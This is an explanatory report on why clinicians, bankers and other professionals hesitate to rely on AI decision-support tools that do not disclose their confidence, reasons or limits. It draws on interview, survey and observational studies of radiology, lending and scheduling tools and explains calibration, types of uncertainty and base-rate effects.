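# Why professionals hesitate to rely on AI decision support when its certainty and risks are not disclosed

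## What does it mean for an AI system to leave its certainty and risks undisclosed?

AI decision support is software that gives a prediction, warning or recommendation to a person who keeps some part in the decision. Radiologists use it to look for tumours on scans, ward managers to forecast how many nurses a shift will need, and bankers to assess loan applications. Many of these systems present a result without indicating how likely it is to be right, where the system tends to fail or what the consequences of a mistake would be. Professionals often hesitate to act on such results, but this does not show that the missing information is the reason or that they are wrong to hesitate.

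*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes a lung cancer tool at a large US teaching hospital that gave results without explanation. Radiologists read a CT scan on their own, then clicked an icon to see the tool's result, a circle at a precise spot on the image. The circle marked a possible nodule, a small growth that is common and occasionally cancerous. The hospital's mammography tool similarly drew shapes over suspect tissue "with no further information".

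A radiologist looking at the circle cannot tell whether the spot barely crossed the software's threshold or far exceeded it. The radiologist also cannot tell which feature prompted the mark, such as size, density or a sharp edge, or why a similar spot nearby was not marked. The screen does not show how the tool performs on a blurred scan or on tissue behind a rib, or how many circles like this one turn out to be blood vessels. A scan without circles is just as hard to interpret, because the lungs may be healthy or may contain a type of nodule that the tool misses.

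The system also doesn't disclose its risk, meaning the chance that an output is wrong together with the harm that acting on it would do. A false circle may lead to another scan for the patient, while a missing one may delay cancer treatment by months.

Software that only marks images is a recognised type of product. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, defines computer-assisted detection devices as systems that mark, highlight or otherwise direct attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. Diagnostic software falls into a separate class. The complaint about unexplained marks is older than today's software. *Holding AI to Account* (2022) draws on studies of breast-screening prompts going back to 2003, in which radiologists had to work out for themselves why the software had marked a feature.

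### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the system's output. A doctor may rely on a warning without trusting it, ordering the blood test only because hospital rules require it. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) distinguish both from adoption, a person's choice to consult a tool regularly. Someone who has adopted a tool can still override it by replacing its recommendation with their own decision.

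Overriding an AI system's advice is a mistake only when the advice is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Users can also accept correct advice or reject incorrect advice, which makes four combinations in all.

| | The person follows the advice | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
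| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Low use of a tool shows that people often reject its advice, but not how often that advice was correct. Suppose a tool makes 100 marks and a radiologist dismisses 80 of them. If 75 of the dismissed marks were false alarms, the other five were correct, and the radiologist under-relied on the tool five times. If only 20 were false alarms, the radiologist under-relied on it 60 times. The override rate is 80% in both cases, so a hospital that knows only this rate knows very little about whether its staff are using the tool badly.

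The table also leaves out what the person would have decided alone. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) accounts for this by sorting advice into better than, similar to or worse than the person's own answer. Where the two are about equally good, ignoring the advice does no harm. For the same reason, this report's definition of under-reliance covers only outputs that would have improved the decision. Experiments can measure this directly by asking for an answer before and after the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this and calculates two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who switches in 12 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 9 of 10 cases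 of the second scores 60% and 90%. That person is too reluctant to take good advice but fairly good at resisting bad advice.

Calculating both rates requires knowing the right answer, which workplaces often lack. At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, radiologists did not get full feedback on how patients fared over time, so it remained unclear whether ignoring the mammography tool helped or hurt.

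### Confidence, reasons and limits

It is more useful to distinguish three kinds of information that an AI system may leave undisclosed than to group them under one term, such as "transparency" or "the black box", as studies often do.

Confidence information is a case-level disclosure of how likely one particular output is to be right, given as a number, range, colour or phrase. Reasons explain why the system produced that output, and opacity is the user's inability to see those reasons. Information about limits is a system-level disclosure that covers the system's general performance, its training data and the kinds of case it handles badly. A system can connect the two levels by checking a case against its known limits. One radiologist in *Making the Invisible Visible* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of 16 workers, wanted such a check, with a warning along the lines of "your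 data doesn't match how I was trained".

Developers can supply any one of these without the others. MammoScreen, a mammography product, scores each finding from 1 to 10 for how suspicious it is and at first marks only those scoring 5 or more, according to a device summary on Innolitics's website. The score helps a radiologist rank findings but does not explain why a finding is suspicious. Nor can the radiologist tell from a score of 7 alone how many findings with that score prove to be cancer.

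Loan software often has the opposite gap. The underwriting systems in the interviews by Lee and colleagues returned a definite verdict, sometimes with a remark such as "multiple high-risk factors". Even with that thin reason, the banker could not see whether the applicant had narrowly failed or was nowhere near approval. For the lung tool, published research put the detection rate close to that of radiologists, so there was information about the system as a whole, but the circle came with neither a confidence level nor reasons.

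A single tool can show its confidence for some outputs and its reasons for others. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that forecasts staffing needs and suggests changes to the rota. Its forecasts come with 95% prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the actual figure 95 times in 100, but no reasons. The researchers drew these intervals by hand to suit the study tasks. The suggestions come with short reasons, such as a reduction in overstaffing, but no indication of how confident the system is in them.

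One kind of information does not make up for the lack of another. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that interpret tumour mutations, points out that an explanation cannot compensate for a poorly calibrated model or unreliable evidence. A clear account of why the software flagged a mutation may make a weak result look stronger than it is.

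### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

An output can be uncertain because the data are variable or ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty, or because the model has not learned enough, which they call epistemic uncertainty. If a patient's breathing blurs a scan, for example, a smudge may look equally like a nodule or a blood vessel, and even a model with unlimited training would have to guess. Epistemic uncertainty arises when, for instance, a tool trained only on adult scans is given a child's scan. More training data of the right kind, such as children's scans, would reduce it.

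Whether a model is uncertain because the data are ambiguous or because it lacks knowledge affects what a professional should do next. Ambiguous data call for another test, while missing knowledge calls for another adviser, since repeating the scan will not help. A single confidence figure does not show which situation applies. For example, ten versions of a model that differ slightly in training might all put the chance of cancer at 50%, or five might put it at 0% and five at 100%. The average is 50% either way, but the matching estimates suggest that the image is ambiguous, while the conflicting ones suggest that the model lacks knowledge.

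A widely used formula makes the split exact:

H(y | x) = E[H(y | θ, x)] + I(y ; θ | x)

In this equation, x is the scan, y is the diagnosis and θ is the version of the model. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the first term is the average uncertainty within each version (aleatoric), and the second measures how much the versions disagree (epistemic). If all ten versions give a probability of 50%, the equation reads 1 = 1 + 0. If five assign 100% to one diagnosis and five assign 100% to the other, it reads 1 = 0 + 1.

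Researchers disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a model that has narrowed the possibilities to two opposite answers, much like the split vote above. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement would put it at the maximum here, while those who define it by how many candidate models remain plausible would put it close to zero, since only two are left. The paper also reports experiments in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so showing users both numbers might tell them little more than showing one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds the division between the two contradictory and proposes a replacement.

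Aleatoric uncertainty can shrink when something extra is measured, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, even though it is usually called "irreducible". For example, a second scan from another angle may separate the nodule from the vessel. However, a model with more inputs needs more data to learn from, and *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that epistemic uncertainty often grows as a result. The two terms are still useful for asking what would make an answer more certain, but less useful as two separate measurements.

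### Why 95% accuracy says little about one case

A tool's overall accuracy, even when reported correctly, can differ greatly from the chance that a particular result is right. Suppose a vendor reports that a tool is 95% accurate, and it is right about 95% of patients with a disease and 95% of those without it. If 1% of 10,000 patients have the disease, the tool flags 95 of the 100 sick patients and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags are correct, about one in six, whereas a patient without a flag is healthy more than 99.9% of the time.

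Users also need to know what the percentage measures. Published studies of a tool that estimates children's bone age from hand x-rays reported over 95% agreement with radiologists on whether a child's development was normal or abnormal. When Lebovitz and colleagues watched radiologists use it, the tool's bone age roughly matched theirs in about a third of cases. Both figures can be correct, because two estimates of a child's bone age can differ and still fall within the normal range. But a radiologist who had read only the first figure would expect the tool's bone age to match their own more often than it did.

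Averages can also hide blind spots, which are kinds of cases on which a system does badly without the user, and sometimes the developer, knowing it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest x-rays. The model's overall AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that the model kept missing patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had drains, the average mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worst on untreated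 patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

The same team found a milder version in a hip fracture model. The model caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is likely to miss.

Testing by subgroup helps only if someone has thought of the subgroup. US rules for detection devices, summarised in the FDA guidance, require test data with enough cases from important patient groups and image types. But hospital records may not contain the feature that matters. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) both start from this problem, and the second examines failures caused by properties of the image signal itself. Software that compares new cases with the training data can catch obvious mismatches, but the second paper describes how subtle differences in the way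 a machine takes the image can degrade performance without the software detecting them.

Confidence information is meant to help users judge individual outputs, but it can do this only if it is well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual success. Of all outputs given 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Even perfect calibration may not help much. A tool that is right 95% of the time and attaches "95% confident" to every output is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell its good outputs from its bad ones. One clinician in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022) got little from an alert about a 97% confidence score, apparently because it was unclear how common such a score was. A tool can also be well calibrated across all patients but seriously overconfident for a small group, just as an average AUC can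 hide poor performance on patients without drains.

### Fixed outputs and fluent answers

The predictive tools described so far have a fixed set of outputs, such as a mark or no mark, an age, or a yes or no, so developers can count how often each output was right. The accuracy of language models, which generate text in reply to a question, is harder to measure. A paragraph about a patient's treatment may name the right drug but give the wrong dose and omit an allergy, and a doctor would learn little from one percentage for the whole paragraph.

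A language model can write a correct answer and an invented one in the same assured style, so its prose is a poor guide to whether an answer is reliable. Kirchhof and colleagues cite research concluding that such inventions can never be fully prevented. İlgen and colleagues warn that these models can also give convincing explanations when the evidence is uncertain or incomplete. If a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the reply is also generated text, and like any other confidence information, it needs to be checked against how often the chatbot's answers are correct.

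Professionals nevertheless value being able to ask questions. A legal practitioner told Yu and Talwalkar that a lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer but not a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Other interviewees spoke more favourably of chatbots because they allow a back-and-forth.

Kirchhof and colleagues want developers to make more use of that exchange. They argue that much of the uncertainty in a conversation comes from what the user has left out, and that a model could prompt the user for the missing information instead of attaching a number to its answer. If a doctor asks about the dose of a drug without mentioning that the patient's kidneys are failing, the question is ambiguous. An immediate reply with the standard dose conceals a gap that the doctor could have filled in one line.

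## What do professionals say their AI systems fail to tell them?

Professionals tell researchers that their AI systems leave out more than a confidence figure. They also want to know when the system is likely to go wrong, why it reached a result and whether it works on the cases they see. Which of these they want most depends largely on who makes the final decision and who has to defend it.

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) draw this link between information and responsibility from interviews with 16 US workers. An earlier version of the paper, *Making the Invisible Visible*, used the same interviews and attributed resistance to AI to gaps in usability, communication, control and fit with the actual work. The later version sorts the workers' complaints by the system's role in the decision.

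The researchers recruited six people in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, through university mailing lists and workplace flyers. All had regularly used a decision-support system for at least three months. The interviews took place at work and lasted about 90 minutes. Participants demonstrated their system, then discussed its drawbacks, the information they needed and the changes they wanted. The team used 102 codes to label recurring ideas in the transcripts. A second coder independently labelled part of the material and largely agreed with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

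The systems had three roles, which Lee and colleagues call assistant, arbiter and manager.

| Role of the system | Who decides | Who answers for the result | What workers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant (healthcare) | The clinician | The clinician | When the output may be unreliable, and what else the system considered |
| Arbiter (finance) | The system | The banker facing the customer | Why it refused a loan, and what would change the result |
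| Manager (management) | The system sets the default | The worker, especially when departing from the default | How it allocates work over time |

Bankers had to defend decisions they had not made. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes even though some or all of the authority has moved to the AI system. The clinicians both made the decisions and answered for them, but they had difficulty checking the system's advice.

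### A warning about the scan

One of the two radiologists wanted the software to warn him when something about a scan might limit its ability to find a bleed. His examples were the thickness of the slices, their angle, and the mismatch with training data described earlier. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, or slices, and a small bleed can blur into the tissue around it when the slices are thick.

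A confidence score does not provide this warning. Suppose the software reports with 95% confidence that a thickly sliced scan shows no bleed. That score may be well calibrated across all scans but too high for thick ones, because the model is working from the blurred image. Even if the software lowered the score to 70%, the radiologist would not know why, or how to respond. If thick slices are the problem, he can ask for thinner ones, but if the patient is unlike those in the training data, he may do better to disregard the software.

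Clinicians in the study also wanted to see which features had shaped a recommendation and which alternatives the system had evaluated. Lee and colleagues connect these requests to how clinicians reason, because clinicians try to avoid serious errors as well as find the most likely answer. For instance, a doctor who reads "migraine" needs to know whether the software rated a brain bleed as unlikely or never evaluated that possibility.

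A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Physicians in that study said AI tends to give an answer even when they themselves would be uncertain or keep several possibilities open.

Clinicians also want different displays for different kinds of uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI that prescribes drugs autonomously, gave clinicians one scenario with ambiguous evidence and another in which the model lacked knowledge. It did not name the two types of uncertainty, but 59.8% of respondents said the scenarios called for fundamentally different approaches to reviewing the case. When the evidence was ambiguous, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the system to abstain. When the model lacked knowledge, 46.9% wanted it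 to abstain and 36.9% wanted the summary.

### When the system does show its uncertainty

Professionals may lack information they need even when a system displays its confidence well. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) had such a system tried by five psychologists from a nine-person team that screens patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The software uses questionnaire answers and personal details to estimate which of four treatments suits a patient: those for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

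The software repeats each calculation 100 times, randomly switching off about 5% of the network each time. It draws the results for each treatment as a rounded shape on a scale from 0 to 100%. The shape's position shows the estimated probability, and its width shows how much the results vary. The psychologists often confused the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they understood the shapes. One cared less about the probability than about whether the shapes for different treatments overlapped, and thought the team should review the patient if they did.

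The five participants liked the display but found important information missing. All five saw it as a serious limitation that the software could not read what patients had written in their own words. One explained that the scores may point clearly to depression while the text shows that the person is applying for the wrong treatment. A narrow shape on the display would be misleading in such a case, because the repeated calculations can agree while all lacking the decisive fact. Participants also wanted to know how severe the illness was and whether the prediction took suicide risk into account.

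Before using the tool in practice, the psychologists wanted notices of when not to trust it and evidence that it was valid. The request for evidence partly reflects the study's design. The model had a balanced accuracy (its average success rate across the four treatment groups) of 0.79 on patients not in its training data, but the interviewers did not give participants any validation data.

### Answering for someone else's verdict

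The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed needed information they could pass on. One pointed out that refused customers brought their questions to her, not the system. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances who applied for loans. The system approved one and denied the other, and he could not explain why. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record".

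The bankers wanted to know which factors had led to the refusal and what change would reverse it. "Which levers do I need to pull?" one asked. Researchers call an answer to this kind of question a counterfactual explanation. For example, the answer might be that the same application would pass if the customer's monthly debts were $200 lower. Knowing that the system was 80% confident in its refusal would not have told the customer whether to pay off a credit card, ask for a smaller loan or wait a year.

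Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance event. The managers' experience suggested that the system had assessed these customers wrongly, but the software gave them few ways to record such circumstances or change the result. A full explanation would have helped them understand the mistake, but they would still have had little power to correct it.

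Two crew members at a multinational chain had even less say, because software assigned their shifts and stations. One of them wondered why the same colleague was "always, always at the bar" and guessed that the system rewarded speed. To answer that question, workers needed to know what criteria and data the system used and how it distributed good and bad work over several weeks. The system's confidence in a single assignment would not answer it, nor would an explanation of one evening's rota. The workers also had fewer people to ask, because the software had taken over some of the coordination that once put them in contact with managers and colleagues.

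Some of the missing information concerned other people's work. According to the earlier version of the paper, the system did not flag when a worker had failed to update it or had ignored its instructions, and delays followed. Colleagues could therefore be following a plan based on outdated information without knowing it.

These interviews describe a few people's work in detail, but they are weak evidence about professionals in general. Nine of the 16 participants were aged 30 or under, including four of the six clinicians, so many were probably early in their careers. The "management" group includes the two crew members, who complained about being managed by AI, not about using it to manage others. Each role also corresponds to one industry, so Lee and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether bankers wanted counterfactuals because the system made the decision or because they worked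 in finance.

The interviews were also published some time after they took place. *The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) reported a design session held with the same workers directly after the interviews, so the complaints are about systems in use by mid-2024. The sample included only regular users, not people who had tried a system and given up on it.

The complaint about missing reasons does appear elsewhere. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues interviewed 16 people across medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Seven found AI decisions more opaque than human ones and said this made mistakes harder to spot.

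### A survey in intensive and emergency care

In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) measured some of these attitudes. Between February and April 2025, they surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, of whom 39 worked in intensive care and 13 in emergency departments. They also interviewed six nurses, three physicians and two advanced practice providers (a group that includes nurse practitioners). Only 22 of the 57 surveyed clinicians had used AI in clinical practice.

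In the survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues interpret this 32-point gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency. The two figures do not support that conclusion, because they measure agreement with different statements. A clinician can value explanations and still doubt the reliability of AI for an unrelated reason, such as errors in patient records.

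The median answer on reliability was neutral, and about three-quarters of respondents were neutral or positive, so the 47% figure also does not mean that the other 53% distrusted AI. The 79% figure comes from a statement about understanding how outputs arise, so it does not show how many clinicians would want a probability beside each recommendation.

Respondents were more likely to say they would trust AI for a stable ward patient (75%) than for a deteriorating ward patient (47%), a critically ill patient in intensive care (44%) or an emergency patient without a diagnosis (44%). The differences between the last three groups were not statistically significant. The questions varied the patient but not what clinicians knew about the system, so missing information about the system cannot by itself explain the drop. Clinicians may have been more cautious because a mistake can do more harm to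 a sicker patient.

In the interviews, some clinicians worried about the data going into the system. An emergency physician said that recorded vital signs contain a lot of "garbage", and a nurse would have trusted AI more if it were clear who had entered the original data. Like the radiologist's request about slice thickness, these concerns are about whether the software has sound data on the individual patient.

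Respondents also reported obstacles other than missing information. Among the 22 who had used AI, 12 cited a lack of trust in its recommendations, 12 cited insufficient training and seven cited disruption to their work.

### Local proof first

Clinicians interviewed in Jordan wanted evidence from their own hospitals before relying on AI. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026). They recruited from eight institutions in Amman, Irbid and Zarqa, choosing participants who varied in profession, seniority and workplace. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and 17 were in Arabic.

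A senior cardiologist wanted proof that a system "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". Others gave reasons why results from abroad might not apply. An infectious disease specialist said that bacteria in Jordan and the United States have different patterns of antibiotic resistance, so a model trained on American prescribing could recommend the wrong drug. A pharmacist said that many patients don't mention the herbal treatments they take because they don't think of them as medicine. A system that lacks this information may miss a dangerous interaction.

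Professionals also have a statistical reason to want local evidence. In the earlier example of a tool with 95% accuracy, only about one flag in six was correct when 1% of patients had the disease. At a hospital where 5% of patients had the disease, the same tool would correctly flag 475 of the 500 sick patients in every 10,000 and wrongly flag 475 of the 9,500 healthy ones, so half of its flags would be correct. Confidence figures that are well calibrated at one hospital can also be wrong at another.

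Seventeen of the 22 participants worried about AI giving wrong answers with apparent certainty. A surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually leaves clues, such as a missed question or hesitation in the doctor's voice. AI may give no such clue when it is wrong, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it. A confidence display could provide that warning, but only if the system's confidence falls when it is wrong. Otherwise, the display would make the problem worse, which is another reason to test it locally first.

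Some professionals did not want to judge the evidence themselves. A senior oncology nurse could not independently evaluate an algorithm but would trust a tool that the hospital had verified. For that nurse, validation data would be more useful if the hospital's experts had it than if it appeared on the ward screen. A radiologist, by contrast, wanted hospitals to teach trainee doctors how to read a validation study, including how to check which patients it tested and how the system failed.

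Clinicians who want performance figures may need more than a single summary figure. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a clinician said that an AUC of 0.88 was not enough if the balance between sensitivity and specificity was wrong for the clinical question. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a tool catches, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. A doctor trying to rule out a dangerous condition needs high sensitivity, and the AUC alone does not show whether the tool has it.

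Participants in Jordan, like those at Emory, were more cautious when a mistake would have more serious consequences. One clinician was comfortable with AI flagging an abnormal heart tracing but not with it choosing a drug: "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it." However, many participants were describing what they expected of AI, not their experience of it. One general practitioner had never seen it used in a clinic and could not say whether to trust it. Abu Assab and colleagues therefore treat their findings as perceptions rather than a record of how clinicians in Jordan use AI.

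### Stated wishes and actual decisions

Interviews and surveys can show what information professionals find missing and why they want it. Some of their reasons are specific enough to test. For example, a hospital could check whether its software misses more bleeds on thickly sliced scans. But these studies did not compare professionals' real decisions with and without that information, so they cannot show that disclosure would change or improve those decisions.

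The Emory study gives reason to doubt that what people say they want predicts what they would use. All 57 survey respondents rated transparency as important or very important. But when the researchers showed 11 interviewees mock alerts recommending a different intravenous fluid, eight preferred the version that did not mention that the recommendation came from AI. Some said they were tired of seeing the term. People can evidently want to know why a recommendation makes sense without wanting to be told that it came from AI.

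The 57 survey respondents chose antibiotic selection more often than any other use for AI. But five physicians and advanced practice providers who worked through a septic shock case were sceptical of using AI to choose antibiotics when a case was uncomplicated. They were more open to using it for complex decisions, such as managing fluids later in treatment. Five people are too few to overturn the survey result, but the contrast shows that support for AI in general may not carry over to a particular decision.

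Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that let them accept or reject the new fluid over one that changed the order automatically and left them to cancel it. Darla and colleagues warn that busy staff may miss optional alerts. They use the term "preference-effectiveness paradox" for the possibility that the design clinicians like best is not the one that works best. Their test cannot determine whether this is the case, because each pair of alerts differed in several ways and everyone saw the pairs in the same order.

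Asking for more information in an interview is also easy, whereas reading it at work takes time. The Danish psychologists wanted more information from their tool, but one said screening "needs to go fast", and another expected to look mainly at the shapes and click further only when a case was unclear. The radiologist who wanted warnings about scan quality might stop reading them if they appeared on every scan. Finding out would require giving the warnings to only some radiologists, using scans with known diagnoses, and counting the bleeds each group missed.

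## What do clinicians do when AI advice conflicts with their own judgement?

Clinicians who disagree with an AI system may check its advice against the evidence, dismiss it after a glance or adopt only part of it. Their choice seems to depend on whether they have the time and material to check the advice, and whether earlier checks were worth the effort.

Lebovitz and colleagues made the closest observations at Urbanside, their name for the US teaching hospital with the lung, mammography and bone-age tools described earlier. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in chest, breast and children's imaging. They took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews, 12 of them formal and the rest during work or short breaks. Radiologists often explained their thinking aloud to trainees, so the researchers could follow their reasoning as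 they made a diagnosis.

All three tools used neural networks, and none provided an explanation for its output. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's output, so differences were easy to spot. In every department, the radiologist's opinion differed from the tool's output in most of the observed cases.

### Lung scans: checking each circle

Chest radiologists were often unsure whether they were seeing a nodule before they opened the tool's results. A nodule looks like a small white circle on a CT scan, but so do hundreds of normal vessels and bits of bone. Nodules are also hard to see in lung tissue behind the ribs. "Am I hallucinating a nodule?" one radiologist wondered aloud. Radiologists had less doubt about whether a nodule might be cancer, because they had fairly explicit criteria, such as a size above 5 mm or growth since an earlier scan.

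Sometimes the tool did not mark a nodule that the radiologist had found. More often, it circled a spot that the radiologist had not flagged. The radiologists could not see why, and at first the circles made them less certain. They responded with what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices, which are ways of relating the tool's claim to one's own knowledge. A check went roughly as follows:

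1. The radiologist zoomed in on the circled spot and scrolled back and forth through the neighbouring slices. A white circle that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly is more likely to be a nodule.
2. The radiologist changed the contrast of the image to judge the spot's density, size and shape.
3. If the patient had earlier scans, the radiologist looked for the same spot on them. A nodule that has stayed the same size for five years is probably harmless.
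4. The radiologist then accepted the circle, overruled it or combined the two opinions into a new one.

One radiologist was puzzled when the AI tool circled three spots he had not flagged. He checked each spot, overruled the tool on one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another radiologist recognised that two unexpected circles marked normal bone protruding from the chest wall. The tool gave no explanation in either case, and the radiologists found the evidence they needed in the scan. Radiologists who overruled the tool in this way were more confident in their final diagnosis than before, so even a wrong circle could be useful.

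The chest radiologists thought these checks were worth the extra time. When a technical fault kept the AI results from loading one afternoon, a radiologist messaged the technician, then phoned, and read another patient's scan while she waited. She finished the report without the tool, but reluctantly, because it occasionally found something real that she had missed.

### Mammograms: a brief look, then dismissal

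Each breast radiologist typically assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per case. Finding an abnormality was difficult, but deciding whether it was cancer caused more anguish. Radiologists had to weigh the abnormality's shape and edges against earlier images, family history and genetic risk, and colleagues often disagreed.

The tool gave little help with this decision. It marked a mass with a star, a calcification (a fleck of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) with a triangle, and both together with a plus sign. The symbol showed what kind of abnormality the tool had detected, but not why the tool had marked it or how strongly it suggested cancer. One radiologist could not understand why the tool had marked some calcifications and left others that looked identical.

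Breast radiologists usually glanced at the area the tool had marked and dismissed the result, or "blew it off", as one put it. They had often already examined the spot and decided that it was a scar or had not changed in years. They gave just as little weight to missing marks, and would not cancel a biopsy of a worrying lump just because the tool had not marked it. Some radiologists made an exception for very dense breasts, where the tool could detect tiny calcifications better than they could.

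Thorough checks would also have taken a lot of time. One extra minute for each of 100 patients would add an hour and 40 minutes to the working day.

### Bone age: no new evidence to examine

The children's radiologists considered bone age assessments straightforward. They compared one x-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has a standard image for each year of age. On some days they did seven or eight, among 40 to 50 other examinations. Many welcomed the tool because they thought a computer would be good at matching patterns.

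The software entered a bone age in the draft report in years and months, such as "11 years 8 months". Radiologists do not normally measure it that finely, and one said she could not have explained such a figure if asked. Her colleagues did not know which bones the tool relied on. Some suspected it gave weight to the wrist, which they considered less reliable than the fingers.

In one case, a radiologist judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the AI tool estimated close to 10. To find out why, she rechecked the same x-ray and textbook, found nothing new, and concluded that the tool was overestimating. Her colleagues also rarely changed their estimates after a disagreement. For bone age, there was only one image, which the radiologist had already read, whereas a chest radiologist could examine a suspicious spot from several angles.

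Lebovitz and colleagues call the pattern in the breast and children's departments unengaged "augmentation", meaning that people open the AI result but ignore it or accept it without relating it to their own reasoning. Nearly all the cases they describe from these departments are dismissals, so their study is better evidence that clinicians dismiss AI advice than that they accept it blindly.

### Why only the lung department regularly used the results

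| | Lung | Breast | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main doubt before using the tool** | Whether every nodule had been found | Whether an abnormality was cancer | Little doubt |
| **Evidence for checking the tool** | Many CT slices, adjustable contrast, earlier scans | Several mammogram views, earlier images, patient records | One x-ray and a textbook |
| **Time** | Heavy workload | Under three minutes per patient | Seven or eight cases among 40 to 50 other examinations |
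| **Usual response to disagreement** | Check, then accept, overrule or combine | Brief look, then dismissal | Reread the x-ray and keep the first estimate |

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be explained by how far the tool reduces uncertainty, how much time people have and how rich their other evidence is. Evidence alone is not enough to explain it, because the breast radiologists had three-dimensional images, earlier mammograms and medical records but still dismissed the marks. Time pressure does not fully explain it either, since the chest radiologists were also overstretched and still checked the circles.

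The perceived value of each tool is an explanation that better fits all three departments. The lung tool helped radiologists avoid missing a nodule, which was the chest radiologists' most pressing worry. The mammography tool mainly highlighted tissue, but deciding what to do about it was harder. The bone-age tool gave a second opinion on something radiologists already felt able to judge.

However, clinicians learn a tool's value partly by checking its advice. Chest radiologists kept checking because they sometimes found real nodules that way, while breast radiologists had spent years looking at marks that seemed useless. People who routinely dismiss a tool may not notice if it gets better. The vendor had updated the mammography software several times, but a radiologist who barely looked at the marks would have had little chance to judge the improvement.

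Attitudes to AI were similar across the departments, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, so neither attitude nor seniority is a likely explanation. But three departments are too few to show how much each of the other factors mattered, especially as the departments differed in several ways at once.

Urbanside's radiologists asked a colleague for an opinion when they were particularly unsure. The AI software assessed every patient, so its results sometimes conflicted with their judgement even in simple cases where they hadn't wanted help.

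### Missing reasons or missing certainty?

The three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity cannot explain why only one department used its tool. It may explain why clinicians in all three departments found it unsettling when their judgement conflicted with the tool's result. None of the tools gave reasons or a confidence level, so the study cannot show which omission mattered more.

Most of the radiologists' complaints were about the reasons for the tool's output, such as which parts of the image it used. In some cases, though, confidence information alone might have resolved the disagreement. If the bone-age tool had estimated the boy's age at 9 years 10 months, give or take a year, the radiologist's upper estimate of 9 would have fallen within that range, and there would have been little to disagree about. A map of the areas that influenced the estimate would instead have shown whether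 the tool was relying on the wrist. Such maps were technically possible for this algorithm, but Urbanside had not installed them.

A breast radiologist might have used a score to choose which marks to spend some of those three minutes on. Experiments are needed to test whether people decide better with such scores, because the observations at Urbanside cannot show this.

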